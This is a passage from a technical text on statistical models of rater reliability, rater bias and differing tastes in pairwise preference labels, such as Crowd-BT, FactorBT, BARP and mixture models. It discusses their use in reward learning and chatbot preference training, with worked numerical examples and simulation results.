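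*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gets a similar effect by putting the Crowd-BT formula into DPO and several related methods. It weights each label by w and its reverse by 1 − w, so training on a label with w near 0 pushes the language model towards the response that the rater rejected. In one example, the task was to classify a text with a single number. The labelled winner gave the right number followed by a long series of invented exercises, while the labelled loser gave the number and a one-line explanation. The fitted w for this label was 0.037.

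Cao and colleagues also trained on MultiPref, a set of human comparisons from 227 identified raters. Most of the estimated agreement probabilities were close to 1, but some were much lower. They measured each trained model's win rate, which is how often an AI rater preferred its answers to reference answers, after correcting for length. The win rate rose from 36.7% with plain DPO to 41.1% with their method for a Llama model, and from 28.8% to 31.8% for a Mistral model. But knowing who the raters were may not explain much of the gain. On another data set, without rater identities, they gave all labels one common η, which still discounts surprising labels, and the Mistral model's win rate rose from 28.5% to 35.5%.

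The method also discounts correct labels when the current utilities are wrong. Cao and colleagues warn that a badly misaligned starting model could cause the method to rely on the wrong labels. They started from models already trained to follow instructions and did not run into the problem.

### Both kinds of mistake at once

Nothing stops a rater from being both insensitive and careless. The model with both parameters is

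P = (1 − η_k) + (2η_k − 1) σ(γ_k Δ).

Setting η_k = 1 gives the sensitivity model, and setting γ_k = 1 gives Crowd-BT. Including the agreement probability η_k keeps occasional slips from distorting the estimate of sensitivity γ_k. Suppose a rater with γ = 1 and η = 0.98 labels 100 pairs with a gap of 6 and gets two wrong, about the expected number. Fitting a model with sensitivity alone to this 98% success rate gives γ = log(49)/6 = 0.65. The fitted model then predicts that this rater picks the better response 66% of the time at a gap of 1, when the true figure is 72%. However, including both parameters means estimating a second one for every rater. *Psychophysical measurements in children* notes that estimates of the lapse rate and the slope interact in adaptive tests, and a rater with 20 labels, few of them on clear pairs, will rarely provide enough data to separate the two.

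Jin and colleagues correctly object that label reversal departs from Thurstone's additive noise. With additive noise of any fixed distribution, a wide enough gap in quality between two responses outweighs nearly every error, so the probability of picking the better response approaches 1 as the gap grows. Under Crowd-BT, that probability approaches η_k instead.

Their second objection is that Crowd-BT has no natural extension to rankings of three or more items. In the sensitivity model, the rater adds an error to each utility and sorts the results, which works for any number of items. Reversal could be extended in more than one way. The rater could reverse a ranking drawn from the shared model, or could rank by the utilities −r. These two rules are equivalent for two items but not for three. Suppose items A, B and C have strengths 4, 1 and 1, and the errors are Gumbel. The shared model gives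 the order A, B, C with probability 4/6 × 1/2 = 33.3%, so a rater who reverses rankings reports C, B, A with the same probability. A rater who uses −r has strengths 1/4, 1 and 1, and reports C, B, A with probability 1/2.25 × 1/1.25 = 35.6%.

Neither objection matters much when the data are pairs and the mistakes are slips. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), had contractors compare video clips one to two seconds long, at three to five seconds per comparison, to train simulated robots and players of Atari games. When they fitted the reward, they assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make some errors however large the difference. This is Crowd-BT with η = 0.95 for everybody. The agreement probability is also easier to interpret than a sensitivity, since it always lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend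 on the unit of utility. Chen and colleagues also criticized an earlier model, which gave each rater a noise variance, because it could not distinguish a spammer from a rater who reverses labels. A model that allows negative sensitivities, as Jin and colleagues' does, can make that distinction too.

### Simulations with good and bad raters

Chen and colleagues first tested Crowd-BT on 100 simulated items with true scores between 1 and 100. They picked 400 pairs at random and had 10 of 100 simulated raters label each pair, for 4,000 labels in all. Each rater reported the true order with probability η_k, however close the two items were, so the simulation contained only the kind of error that Crowd-BT describes and no insensitive raters. They drew the values of η_k from beta distributions with different means, and measured the share of item pairs that the estimated ranking put in the true order.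 A random ranking would score about 0.5.

The model was fitted from two starting points. One set every η_k to 1, and the other set each η_k to the rater's score on five pairs with known answers.

| Mean agreement probability | Pooled Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, all start at 1 | Crowd-BT, five known pairs per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.909 | 0.882 | 0.899 | 0.899 |
| 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.918 | 0.917 |
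| 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| 0.500 | 0.542 | 0.849 | 0.850 |
| 0.333 | 0.171 | 0.109 | 0.897 |
| 0.166 | 0.144 | 0.122 | 0.878 |

When most raters were good, Crowd-BT gained about two to seven points over the pooled model, and the starting point made no difference. Modelling raters helped most in the row with a mean of 0.5. There, the good and reversed labels nearly cancel in the pooled fit, but Crowd-BT can separate the two groups of raters and use both. With an all-ones start, which group it treats as good depends on which way the pooled labels happen to lean, and 0.542 is only just above chance. Another draw of raters from the same distribution could easily have reversed the ranking.

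When the mean fell to 0.333, the ranking did reverse. Its score was 0.109, and flipping it would give 0.891, about as good as the 0.897 from the better start. Crowd-BT had therefore found the right order and grouped the raters correctly, but with the ranking reversed. This happened because the all-ones start trusts the majority of raters, who were wrong here. The labels could not correct the mistake because Crowd-BT has the same sign ambiguity as the sensitivity model, with 1 − η_k in place of −γ_k.

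Five answers measure one rater very crudely, since they allow only six possible scores. But 100 raters supply 500 answers, which is plenty to show whether most raters are reversing labels. Chen and colleagues suggest that, if no expert is available, one could treat a pair as known when more than 10 raters voted on it and at least 90% of them agreed. This would not have helped in the last two rows, where near-unanimous answers would mostly be wrong.

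The same ambiguity is more dangerous in reward learning, where a reversed reward trains an agent to do the opposite of what people want. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) compare Crowd-BT with the sensitivity model that allows negative values, choose the second, and use it to train simulated robots. They start the reward at zero, so every rater has equal weight at first and the larger group of raters determines the reward's direction. In their synthetic tests, the learned reward had the correct direction in about 99% of the settings in which reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones.

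In another simulation, with a mean agreement probability of 0.667, Chen and colleagues kept the number of labels at 4,000 and varied how many pairs they covered. With 20 labels on each of 200 pairs, Crowd-BT put up to 81% of item pairs in the right order. With 10 labels on each of 400 pairs it reached 89%, and with one label on each of 4,000 pairs it reached 96%, compared with 85% for the pooled model. The correlation between estimated and true agreement probabilities was about 0.95 or higher in every case. Finding the bad raters therefore doesn't require repeated labels on the same pair, as long as each rater's pairs share items with other raters' pairs. This matters for chatbot training data, where a pair often gets only one label.

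### Reading difficulty and other real labels

Chen and colleagues collected the reading-difficulty comparisons that Jin and colleagues later used. The documents had known school grades from 1 to 12. The raters were in the United States and Canada, and each could contribute at most 40 comparisons. The table shows the share of document pairs that each method put in the right order, using that method's best weight on the imaginary comparisons.

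| Method | Share in the right order |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair, then Bradley-Terry | 0.670 |
| Pooled Bradley-Terry | 0.682 |
| Bradley-Terry with a noise variance for each rater | 0.686 |
| Crowd-BT | 0.698 |

Majority voting did worst, probably because it treats a 3 to 2 split the same as a unanimous vote. Crowd-BT beat the pooled model by 1.6 percentage points, a small gain compared with those in the simulations. Chen and colleagues describe these raters as fairly good overall, and about half had an estimated η_k close to 1. These estimates are imprecise because each rater gave only about 20 labels. A rater who reverses 5% of labels has a 36% chance of reversing none in 20.

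Shejole and colleagues repeated the comparison on a slightly smaller version of the data and got 70.0% for Crowd-BT, 69.5% for the sensitivity model and 68.0% for the pooled model. Jin and colleagues had found the sensitivity model marginally ahead of Crowd-BT on these data. The difference between the two rater models is so small, and changes sign with the details of the fit, that we can't infer from it which kind of mistake the raters were making.

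Shejole and colleagues also used 250,249 comparisons in which 4,091 raters judged which of two people in photographs was older. The pooled model scored 79.01%, Crowd-BT 79.17% and the sensitivity model 79.20%. The gain was tiny partly because the data collectors had already removed raters who failed on pairs with a large age difference, the same raters who would have had a low η_k.

They then put bad raters back in by adding artificial ones who chose at random, always favoured one side of the screen, or gave inverted answers, until these made up 44% of the total. The pooled model's accuracy dropped substantially. The sensitivity models held up best, followed by Crowd-BT. In their simulations, Crowd-BT also lost accuracy faster when each rater supplied only a few labels, but the sensitivity model had generated those labels, which gave it an advantage.

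### Choosing the pair and the rater together

If some raters are much better than others, a platform can save money by choosing who labels what. Chen and colleagues keep a running estimate of each item's utility and each rater's agreement probability η_k, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. Before buying a label, they calculate how much each possible answer would change the estimates, for every combination of two items and a rater, and then buy the label with the largest expected change. An exploration weight sets how much a change in η_k counts relative to a change in the utilities.

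With a weight of zero, the method does not account for what it could learn about raters. In a simulation with a mean agreement probability of 0.667, the ranking improved quickly at first and then got worse, because the method sent many pairs to bad raters without detecting them. A weight of 30 put too much emphasis on testing raters, which took up most of the first few hundred labels. A weight of 5 did better than either.

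On the reading data, the best accuracy after all 12,728 labels was 0.684. The table shows how many labels each strategy needed to get close to it.

| Share of the best accuracy | Weight 0 | Weight 5 | Weight 20 | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 450 | 850 | 2,150 |
| 95% | 700 | 850 | 2,450 | 5,350 |
| 98% | 1,850 | 1,400 | 3,650 | 7,250 |

The method reached 90% of the best accuracy with 400 labels, about 3% of the total. The best accuracy was 0.684, so 90% of it is 0.616. A random ranking already scores 0.5, so the 400 labels gave less than two thirds of the possible improvement. Random choice also needed only 17% of the labels to reach 90%. It is fairer to judge the method by how many fewer labels it needed than random choice, which was about a fifth as many at 90% and, with a weight of 5, at 98%. Ignoring rater quality took the fewest labels for a rough ranking, but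 learning about the raters helped for an accurate one.

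## Raters with systematic biases

Insensitive raters and raters who reverse labels have something in common: given two equally good responses, they pick each one half the time. A rater who likes whatever is on the left of the screen does not, and neither does one who likes long answers. Noise pushes a choice either way at random, whereas a bias pushes it in a definite direction. To add bias to the sensitivity model, we describe each comparison by a list of features x and give rater k a coefficient for every feature:

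P(rater k prefers the first response) = σ(γ_k Δ + b_k·x).

The product b_k·x is the sum of each feature times its coefficient. One feature might be the side of the screen, equal to +1 if the first response is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. Another might be how much longer the first response is, in hundreds of words. If the coefficients are 0.5 and 0.2, and the first response is on the left and 200 words longer, the bias toward it is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. Each feature has to change sign when the two responses swap places in the formula, or the two choice probabilities would not add up to 1.

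Bias shifts the choice curve horizontally, so the rater is indifferent at Δ = −b_k·x/γ_k instead of at zero. A bias of 0.5 against the better response cancels an advantage of 0.5 when γ_k = 1, but an advantage of 2 when γ_k = 0.25. Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not help, because the majority can favour the worse response.

### Strict and lenient raters

One familiar kind of bias does no harm in comparisons. Suppose two raters give marks out of ten to different answers. Answer A deserves 8 and answer B deserves 6, but the rater who marks A is strict and takes off 3 points, while the rater who marks B is lenient and adds 1. B then leads by 7 to 5. If either rater had compared the two answers directly, the severity would have cancelled. A rater who takes c_k off everything perceives a gap of

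(r₁ − c_k) − (r₂ − c_k) = r₁ − r₂ = Δ.

A rater's severity cancels out of a comparison if it lowers both responses' scores equally, so platforms that collect comparisons don't need the per-rater severity parameter that numerical ratings require. However, comparisons can't show whether a rater thought both responses were poor. Severity also doesn't cancel if it differs between the two responses. For example, a rater who is strict only with informal responses is still biased when comparing an informal response with a formal one.

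*Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) compares two ways of collecting labels in simulations. In one, raters labelled items one at a time and the majority decided. In the other, they compared pairs, and an Elo system like the one used in chess turned the results into running scores. When the task was subjective, comparisons gave more accurate classifications under most conditions and were less likely to inflate bias. A majority vote can inflate bias when raters tend to make the same mistake. If each of 25 raters independently has a 60% chance of choosing the same wrong label, the majority chooses it 85% of the time.

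### Favouring one side of the screen

Suppose one response is better than another by Δ = 0.3, and a rater with γ = 1 has a bias of 0.5 towards the response on the left, which they read first. The better response wins with probability σ(0.8), or 69%, when it is on the left, and σ(−0.2), or 45%, when it is on the right. The average over both orders is 57.0%, close to the 57.4% for an unbiased rater. The table repeats the calculation for stronger biases.

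| Push towards the left | Wins on the left | Wins on the right | Average | Gap inferred from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 57.4% | 57.4% | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 69.0% | 45.0% | 57.0% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 78.6% | 33.2% | 55.9% | 0.24 |
| 2 | 90.9% | 15.4% | 53.2% | 0.13 |
| 4 | 98.7% | 2.4% | 50.5% | 0.02 |

Randomising the order keeps the better answer's average win rate above 50%, however strong the bias. It also stops the bias from systematically favouring one system. If a developer always put a new chatbot's answers on the left, this rater would prefer them 55% of the time even if they were worse by 0.3. Because a random position is unrelated to the text, a reward model can't learn from the bias to favour any kind of answer.

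However, randomising does not make individual labels more informative. With a bias of 2, establishing which response is ahead takes between five and six times as many labels as it does with no bias. The inferred gap also shrinks, proportionally more for narrow gaps than for wide ones, so strongly biased raters distort a pooled model in much the same way as insensitive raters do.

Recording the order reduces the harm from the bias further, because the model can then estimate the bias and the gap separately. In the example, the log-odds of a win are 0.8 on the left and −0.2 on the right. Half their sum is 0.3, the true gap, and half their difference is 0.5, the bias. When the bias is 2, fitting it instead of ignoring the order roughly doubles the information each label provides about the gap.

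Position bias is especially easy to measure in an AI rater, because a developer can submit the same pair in both orders without the model remembering the first. If the model is deterministic, it in effect picks the left response whenever γ_k Δ + b_k > 0. Its preference then changes with the order only when the bias outweighs the gap between the responses, and otherwise reflects the rater's view of them. Keeping only the verdicts that stay the same removes the position bias but also discards the closest pairs. If the model reports a probability, we can compute a response's log-odds of being preferred on the left and on the right. Half the difference gives b_k for each pair, which lets us check whether the bias is constant across pairs.

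A model whose only rater parameter is sensitivity can't make these distinctions. For example, if the answers were shown in random order, the least sensitive AI rater in Xu and colleagues' study might have been unable to tell good answers from bad, or it might have distinguished them and still mostly picked the answer in one position.

### Answering from bias alone

A rater's bias need not compete with quality on every pair. Someone might judge most pairs properly and click on the left when tired. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, proposed a model for this behaviour called FactorBT. With probability q_k the rater judges by utility, and otherwise by the irrelevant features alone:

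P(rater k prefers the first response) = q_k σ(Δ) + (1 − q_k) σ(b_k·x).

If b_k is zero, the rater guesses whenever they are not judging, and the model reduces to Crowd-BT with η_k = (1 + q_k)/2. Since q_k cannot be negative, FactorBT cannot describe a rater who reverses most labels.

The difference from the additive formula is greatest on easy pairs. Suppose one rater has γ = 1 and an additive bias of 0.5 towards the left response. Another judges 75.5% of pairs by utility and picks the left response on the rest. When the responses are equally good, both raters pick the left one 62% of the time. The table shows how often each rater picks the better response when it is on the right.

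| Utility gap | Additive push of 0.5 | FactorBT, q = 0.755 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 38% |
| 1 | 62% | 55% |
| 2 | 82% | 67% |
| 4 | 97% | 74% |

A large enough gap between the responses overcomes an additive bias, but under FactorBT the second rater misses about a quarter of the better responses on the right, however obvious they are. When this rater picks the response on the right, the choice must have come from judging the responses, so the label gets as much weight as an ordinary Bradley-Terry label. FactorBT gives less weight only to the rater's choices on the left. In 2016, Qianqian Xu and others published a linear model that identified raters with a position bias so that a platform could discard all their labels. Bugakova and colleagues object that this wastes good labels from people who are biased only when they are tired or confused.

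The paper first tests FactorBT on simulated data with 100 items, 100 raters, 4,000 labels and two irrelevant features. The estimated utilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the true ones, and the parameter that determines q_k had a correlation of 0.81. The correlations for the two bias coefficients were only 0.50 and 0.47. Each rater supplied about 40 labels, and only some of those came from bias, so individual coefficients were hard to estimate even though the model was correct. The paper also reports a ranking accuracy of 0.51, where guessing would score 0.5. An accuracy that low is incompatible with a correlation of 0.92, so it is probably a mistake.

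On the reading-difficulty data, they added artificial raters who always called the left-hand passage harder, until there were as many artificial raters as real ones. FactorBT's accuracy stayed stable while the other methods became less accurate. FactorBT also did best before they added these raters, which they took as evidence of position bias in the original labels. But when Shejole and colleagues reran the methods, FactorBT scored 69.5%, slightly below Crowd-BT, which has no bias term. Discounting unreliable raters may therefore explain all of FactorBT's gain over the pooled model on these data.

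Bugakova and colleagues, who worked at the search company Yandex, ran their last tests on pages of search results, with 20 labels for each query. In one set, raters compared Google's first page of results with Yandex's fifth, so Google's page should obviously win. The pages did not name the search engine, but a rater could recognise it from the fonts or spacing, and Yandex had recruited the raters through its own platform. As the number of artificial left-clicking raters grew, only FactorBT and, surprisingly, the pooled model ranked Google ahead throughout.

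In the other set, Yandex answered the real query and Google answered a spoiled one, such as "Tom" instead of "Tom and Jerry", so Yandex should win. Half of the added raters always chose the left page and half always chose Yandex. FactorBT and Crowd-BT both gave the right result, and Crowd-BT looked more stable. But the raters who always chose Yandex favoured the correct answer, so a model could do well here without correcting for their bias.

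### Misjudging one group's items

If a rater undervalues a whole group of items, the bias acts on the perceived utilities. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, presents a model of this, BARP, which Ferrara and four co-authors first published in 2024. Let g be 1 for an item in a chosen reference group and 0 for any other item. Rater k adds b_k to the utility of every item in the reference group, so

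P(rater k prefers the first item) = σ(Δ + b_k(g₁ − g₂)).

This is the additive formula with γ_k = 1 and one feature. When both items belong to the same group, the bias cancels, as severity does. With several attributes, such as sex and race, each rater has a coefficient for each attribute, and an analyst can add coefficients for particular combinations. The formula's form comes from a 1977 model by Davidson and Beaver for the effect of presentation order, which in sport is called home advantage.

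Ferrara and co-authors simulated 100 items, 70 in one group and 30 in the other, and 50 raters who each labelled 100 pairs. With biases spread evenly between −5 and 5, BARP estimated each rater's bias with a mean squared error below 0.3, or a typical error of about half a unit. As the average bias against one group increased, the other methods ranked that group lower, while BARP's accuracy barely changed. When the biases averaged zero but varied more between raters, Crowd-BT wrongly classified some strongly biased raters as people who reverse labels. BARP's own formula generated all these labels, so the simulations show how well the method works when its assumptions hold.

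How the pairs were divided among raters had little effect on the ranking's accuracy. In one version, half the raters labelled five pairs each and the other half labelled 195 each, and the ranking was about as accurate as when every rater labelled the same number. Five labels are too few to estimate a rater's bias well, but bias in so few labels also has little effect on the ranking.

BARP was tested on real labels using the photograph data, in which raters judged which of two people was older. Its estimates of how far each rater overestimated men's ages relative to women's were roughly normally distributed around zero. Raters with a positive estimate more often judged a man to be older than a woman when he was younger. Their errors on same-sex pairs showed no such pattern.

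This evidence is weaker than it looks because the estimates and the error rates came from the same labels. Each rater judged about 60 pairs. If half of those paired a man with a woman, the estimated bias has a standard error of at least 0.36 from chance alone, and a rater who by chance made several errors in one direction would have both a high estimated bias and a high error rate. Checking the estimates against later labels from the same raters would settle the question. Ferrara also interprets a bias of 1 as one year of age, although the model measures bias in units of noise.

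Correcting for these biases hardly changed the ranking. On the photographs, Shejole and colleagues measured an accuracy of 79.08% for BARP, less than 0.1 percentage points above the pooled model, and 79.16% for FactorBT. Biases that average out across raters mostly cancel in the pooled fit too. In a test with artificial bad raters, BARP and the pooled model did badly, while FactorBT did about as well as Crowd-BT. BARP has no parameter for giving less weight to a careless rater, and neither BARP nor FactorBT combines an additive bias with a separate sensitivity γ_k.

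### Skill and side bias in Crowd-Kit

Crowd-Kit, a free Python library for combining crowdsourced labels, includes a simple version of these ideas that gives each rater a skill and a bias towards the item on the left. *Learning from Crowds with Crowd-Kit* (Ustalov, Pavlichenko and Tseitlin, 2021) credits this method to Bugakova and colleagues, so the method is best understood as FactorBT with the side of the screen as its only feature.

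Toloka's documentation page *crowdkit.aggregation.pairwise.noisy_bt.NoisyBradleyTerry* defines a rater's bias as the probability of choosing the left item. In FactorBT's terms, this has to mean the probability on pairs where the rater is not judging by utility. Otherwise, a fair rater would seem biased if the better item was on the left more often.

Ustalov and co-authors used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the rankings with known values. On the photographs, the correlation was 0.744 with the two rater parameters and 0.737 for the pooled model. On the reading data, it was 0.238 with the parameters and 0.246 without them. The extra parameters made little difference on either data set.

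### Bias or taste

Calling the side of the screen a bias is uncontroversial, because the same response can appear on either side. A response takes its length and style with it wherever it appears. Randomising the order therefore does nothing about a preference for length, and it is no longer obvious that the preference is a mistake. Let ℓ be the length of a response, and let b_k be rater k's coefficient for length. With γ_k = 1, we can group the terms in two ways:

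Δ + b_k(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂) = (r₁ + b_kℓ₁) − (r₂ + b_kℓ₂).

The left side describes a rater who has the same utilities as everyone else but is biased towards length, while the right side describes a rater with personal utilities, in which length is one of the things that make an answer good. Both descriptions give identical choice probabilities, so it is impossible to tell from the labels which one is correct, however many are collected.

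Whether we treat length as a bias or a taste matters when we use the model to score answers. Suppose a short answer has 0.4 more shared utility than an answer that is 200 words longer. A rater who adds 0.3 per 100 words perceives a gap of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and prefers the short answer only 45% of the time. We should drop the length term and rank the short answer first if the term reflects a bias. But if it reflects the rater's taste, dropping it would give them the answer they like less.

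We can call the coefficient a bias only if we have a standard of quality that doesn't come from the rater's choices. For the photographs, that standard is the people's real ages. For chatbot answers, it could be accuracy, if raters are told to judge only that and we have a way to check it. We also have to rule out that longer answers are better by that standard. One test is to pad an answer with repetition, which adds length but no content, and see whether raters still prefer it. If they do, length itself is affecting their choices. Cao and colleagues treated length as a bias when they corrected their AI rater's win rates for it.

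We can call a rater's preference for longer answers a taste only if we have reason to think the rater would stand by it after noticing it. A student who wants every step of a calculation probably would, but a paid rater who skims both answers and takes length as a sign of effort probably would not, even if both have the same length coefficient. If the ratings will be used to train a chatbot for other people, those people must want longer answers too.

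BARP has the same problem when there are no human raters. Ferrara and co-authors took 1,000 law students and treated three measures as raters: the admission test, undergraduate grades and first-year grades. For each measure, they drew 10,000 random pairs and counted the student with the higher score as preferred. The estimated coefficients for sex were 0.33, −0.36 and 0.07. For race they were −1.53, −0.73 and −1.79, all to the disadvantage of non-white students. Under the model, a non-white student has better first-year grades than a white student of equal utility only 14% of the time.

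After removing these coefficients, BARP ranked the two racial groups much closer together. But a bias shared by all raters looks the same in the labels as a real difference between the groups, and Ferrara resolves the ambiguity by assuming that the groups do not differ systematically in true skill. The thesis cites unequal access to education as a reason for correcting the scores. That may be a good reason to change the ranking, but it does not imply that the tests mismeasured the students' performance, since unequal schooling can also produce real differences in performance.

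## Raters who want different things

If a liking for long answers is a taste, then the raters who have it and the raters who prefer short answers have different utilities, and no single ranking suits both. Most raters supply too few labels for us to estimate a separate set of utilities for each of them. A mixture model gets around this by sorting raters into a few types. All raters of type z share a utility function r_z, and a randomly chosen rater belongs to type z with probability π_z. Within a type, the model is Bradley-Terry:

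P(rater k prefers a to b, given type z) = σ(r_z(a) − r_z(b)).

If we don't know who gave a label, we average over the types:

P(a preferred to b) = Σ_z π_z σ(r_z(a) − r_z(b)).

A rater keeps the same type from one comparison to the next, so each label helps predict that rater's other labels. Suppose 70% of raters like long answers, 30% like short ones, and everyone picks their favourite kind 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a rater who picks the short answer once has a 63% chance of being the type that likes short answers, and a rater who does so three times in a row has a 96% chance. *Latent Preference Bandits* (2025) credits Vigneau and others with fitting groups of Bradley-Terry models in this way in 1999. Its own method clusters people by numerical scores they have given, then fits one Bradley-Terry model to each cluster.

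### Individual weights

Tastes may also vary by degree. In the continuous version of the model, each response y has a list of features φ(y), such as its length and its warmth, and rater k has a personal weight for every feature:

r_k(y) = w_k·φ(y).

Fiebig and colleagues' model of consumers has this form, with attribute weights that follow a normal distribution. If the weights take only a few different values across raters, the model again divides raters into types.

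A neural network may compute thousands of features, too many to estimate a weight for each from one rater's 20 labels. Low-rank models assume that each rater's weights are a combination of a few shared patterns. With three patterns, the model describes each rater with three numbers and estimates the patterns from all the raters' labels. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) drops the weighted sum and lets each rater's utility be any function of a few hidden features. Each rater's utilities then need a zero point, which the paper sets by making them average zero.

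Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, start from recorded facts about the rater, such as age and education. If x is the list of facts, the utility is xᵀΘφ(y), where the table Θ holds one parameter for every combination of a fact and a feature. Twenty facts and 4,096 features would need 81,920 parameters. Restricting Θ to rank 3 cuts this to (20 + 4,096) × 3 = 12,348. They also prove a bound on how much reward a chatbot loses because the estimated utilities are imperfect. The bound grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so the rank restriction in this example would shrink it by a factor of about 2.6, ignoring constants. Two raters with the same recorded facts get the same utilities, so the model still treats any disagreement between them as noise.

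### Asking the same rater twice

Suppose 70% of labels favour the first of two responses. The raters might be identical, each choosing the first response with probability 0.7. Or 70% of them might be certain it is better and the other 30% certain it is worse. We can't tell these cases apart from anonymous labels, but we can by asking the same raters a second question.

| Raters | Favour the first response | Two raters agree | One rater gives the same answer twice |
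|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, each 70% likely to pick it | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| 75% for and 25% against, each following their preference 90% of the time | 70% | 58% | 82% |
| 70% certain for, 30% certain against | 70% | 58% | 100% |

The 58% is 0.7² + 0.3², the chance that two independent answers match. If p_k is the probability that rater k picks the first response, two answers from that rater differ with probability 2p_k(1 − p_k). Answers from two different raters differ with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the average of p_k. The second probability minus the average of the first over raters is twice the variance of p_k. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove this without assuming Bradley-Terry or any other formula for the choices. If raters disagree with one another no more often than with themselves, they have no stable differences on that pair of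 responses.

A few repeated questions can be enough to separate the extreme cases. Six identical 70% raters would all repeat their first answers with probability 0.58⁶, or about 4%, and a single changed answer rules out two groups who are certain. But the two answers have to be independent. A rater who remembers the first answer and repeats it will look certain, so the second question should come later, among other pairs. The two items should also swap sides of the screen, because otherwise a rater who always clicks on the left will seem to have a firm opinion.

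A third possible explanation for a 70/30 split is that 40% of raters prefer the first response and the other 60% see no difference but pick at random because the form makes them choose. A "no preference" button can distinguish these indifferent raters from noisy ones, but asking the same rater again can't. In simulations with 512 anonymous labels per pair, Saravanan and colleagues tried to identify whether each pair had noisy labels, stable disagreement or many indifferent raters. Anonymous labels alone did about as well as chance, and only repeats and abstentions together identified all three.

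### Types in anonymous labels

Types can still be detectable from anonymous labels, because an average of several Bradley-Terry models is usually not a Bradley-Terry model. Each pair of items gives one proportion, so n items give n(n − 1)/2 proportions. A model with two types has n − 1 free utilities per type and one mixing probability, or 2n − 1 unknowns. Four items give 6 proportions for 7 unknowns, which is too few, while five items give 10 proportions for 9 unknowns.

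Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, prove that with two types and at least five items, the choice proportions for each pair determine the mixing probability and both sets of utilities, except for which type is labelled first. The result holds for almost all parameter values, with exceptions that include two types with identical utilities, where any mixing probability would fit. It assumes that there are exactly two types, that each follows Bradley-Terry exactly, and that we know the exact choice probability for every pair. The theorem does not give a number of labels that would be enough.

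That number can be very large, because σ is nearly a straight line for small gaps and the average of straight lines is a straight line. Suppose half the raters have a gap of 1 on some pair and half have a gap of 0. Overall, they choose the first response 61.6% of the time, while raters who all had the average gap of 0.5 would choose it 62.2% of the time. It would take about 20,000 labels on that pair for the difference to reach two standard errors, and adjusting the utilities in a pooled model could absorb some of it. In chatbot training data, a response typically appears in one comparison, so sets of five responses that have all been compared with each other are rare.

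Rankings carry more information, because all the comparisons in a ranking come from one person. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) studies the Plackett-Luce extension of Bradley-Terry, in which a person picks a favourite item, then a favourite among the rest, and so on. It proves that two types are identifiable from rankings of four or more items, but that k types are not identifiable from rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer items. Outside special cases, though, up to 24 types are identifiable from rankings of ten items. Gormley and Murphy (2008) fitted four types to ballots from an Irish election with five candidates and interpreted them as voting blocs. By the 2016 theorem, four types are not identifiable even with seven candidates, so a different set of blocs might explain the ballots equally well.

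*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites work by Chidambaram and others, which found that pairwise labels can be insufficient when groups differ in unrecorded ways. That work recommends richer feedback, such as comparisons among three responses. The finding is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' theorem because the theorem requires exactly two types. An easier remedy is to record who gave each label. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier proofs for mixtures relied on having several comparisons known to come from the same type, and recording each rater's identity provides such comparisons.

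### What a pooled model learns from two types

Suppose 60% of raters have a utility gap of +2 in favour of the first response and 40% have a gap of −5. The first response then wins with probability

0.6 σ(2) + 0.4 σ(−5) = 0.528 + 0.003 = 53%.

A pooled model infers a gap of about +0.12 and prefers the first response. But the average gap is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.8, which favours the second. The pooled model gives little weight to the minority's strong feelings because a choice probability can't fall below zero. If the minority's gap were only −2, the first response would win 57.6% of the time, and however negative the gap became, it would still win 52.8%. (Averaging the gaps assumes that a unit of utility means the same in both groups, although a large gap may reflect low noise instead of a strong preference.)

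*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. For the others, the information may determine whether they can afford college. Training on the pooled preferences of both groups makes the chatbot mention the grant less, although mentioning it bothers the majority only slightly and helps the minority a great deal.

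With more than two responses, the pooled model doesn't always follow the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the probability that a response beats a randomly chosen alternative. They assume unlimited labels, that every pair is equally likely to be compared, and that the reward model is flexible enough to give each response any score. The ranking follows the Borda count because the best fit matches each response's predicted number of wins to its actual number, and a higher score always means more predicted wins.

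Consider three responses and raters who never make mistakes. Sixty percent rank them A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority of raters prefers A to each of the other responses, but B has the highest Borda count. The fitted utilities are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, so the pooled model predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but only 40% do. Without C in the data, A would have come first. The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses the platform compared them with.

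The Borda count also gives raters a reason to label dishonestly, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. If the 60% group pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would come first with 60%.

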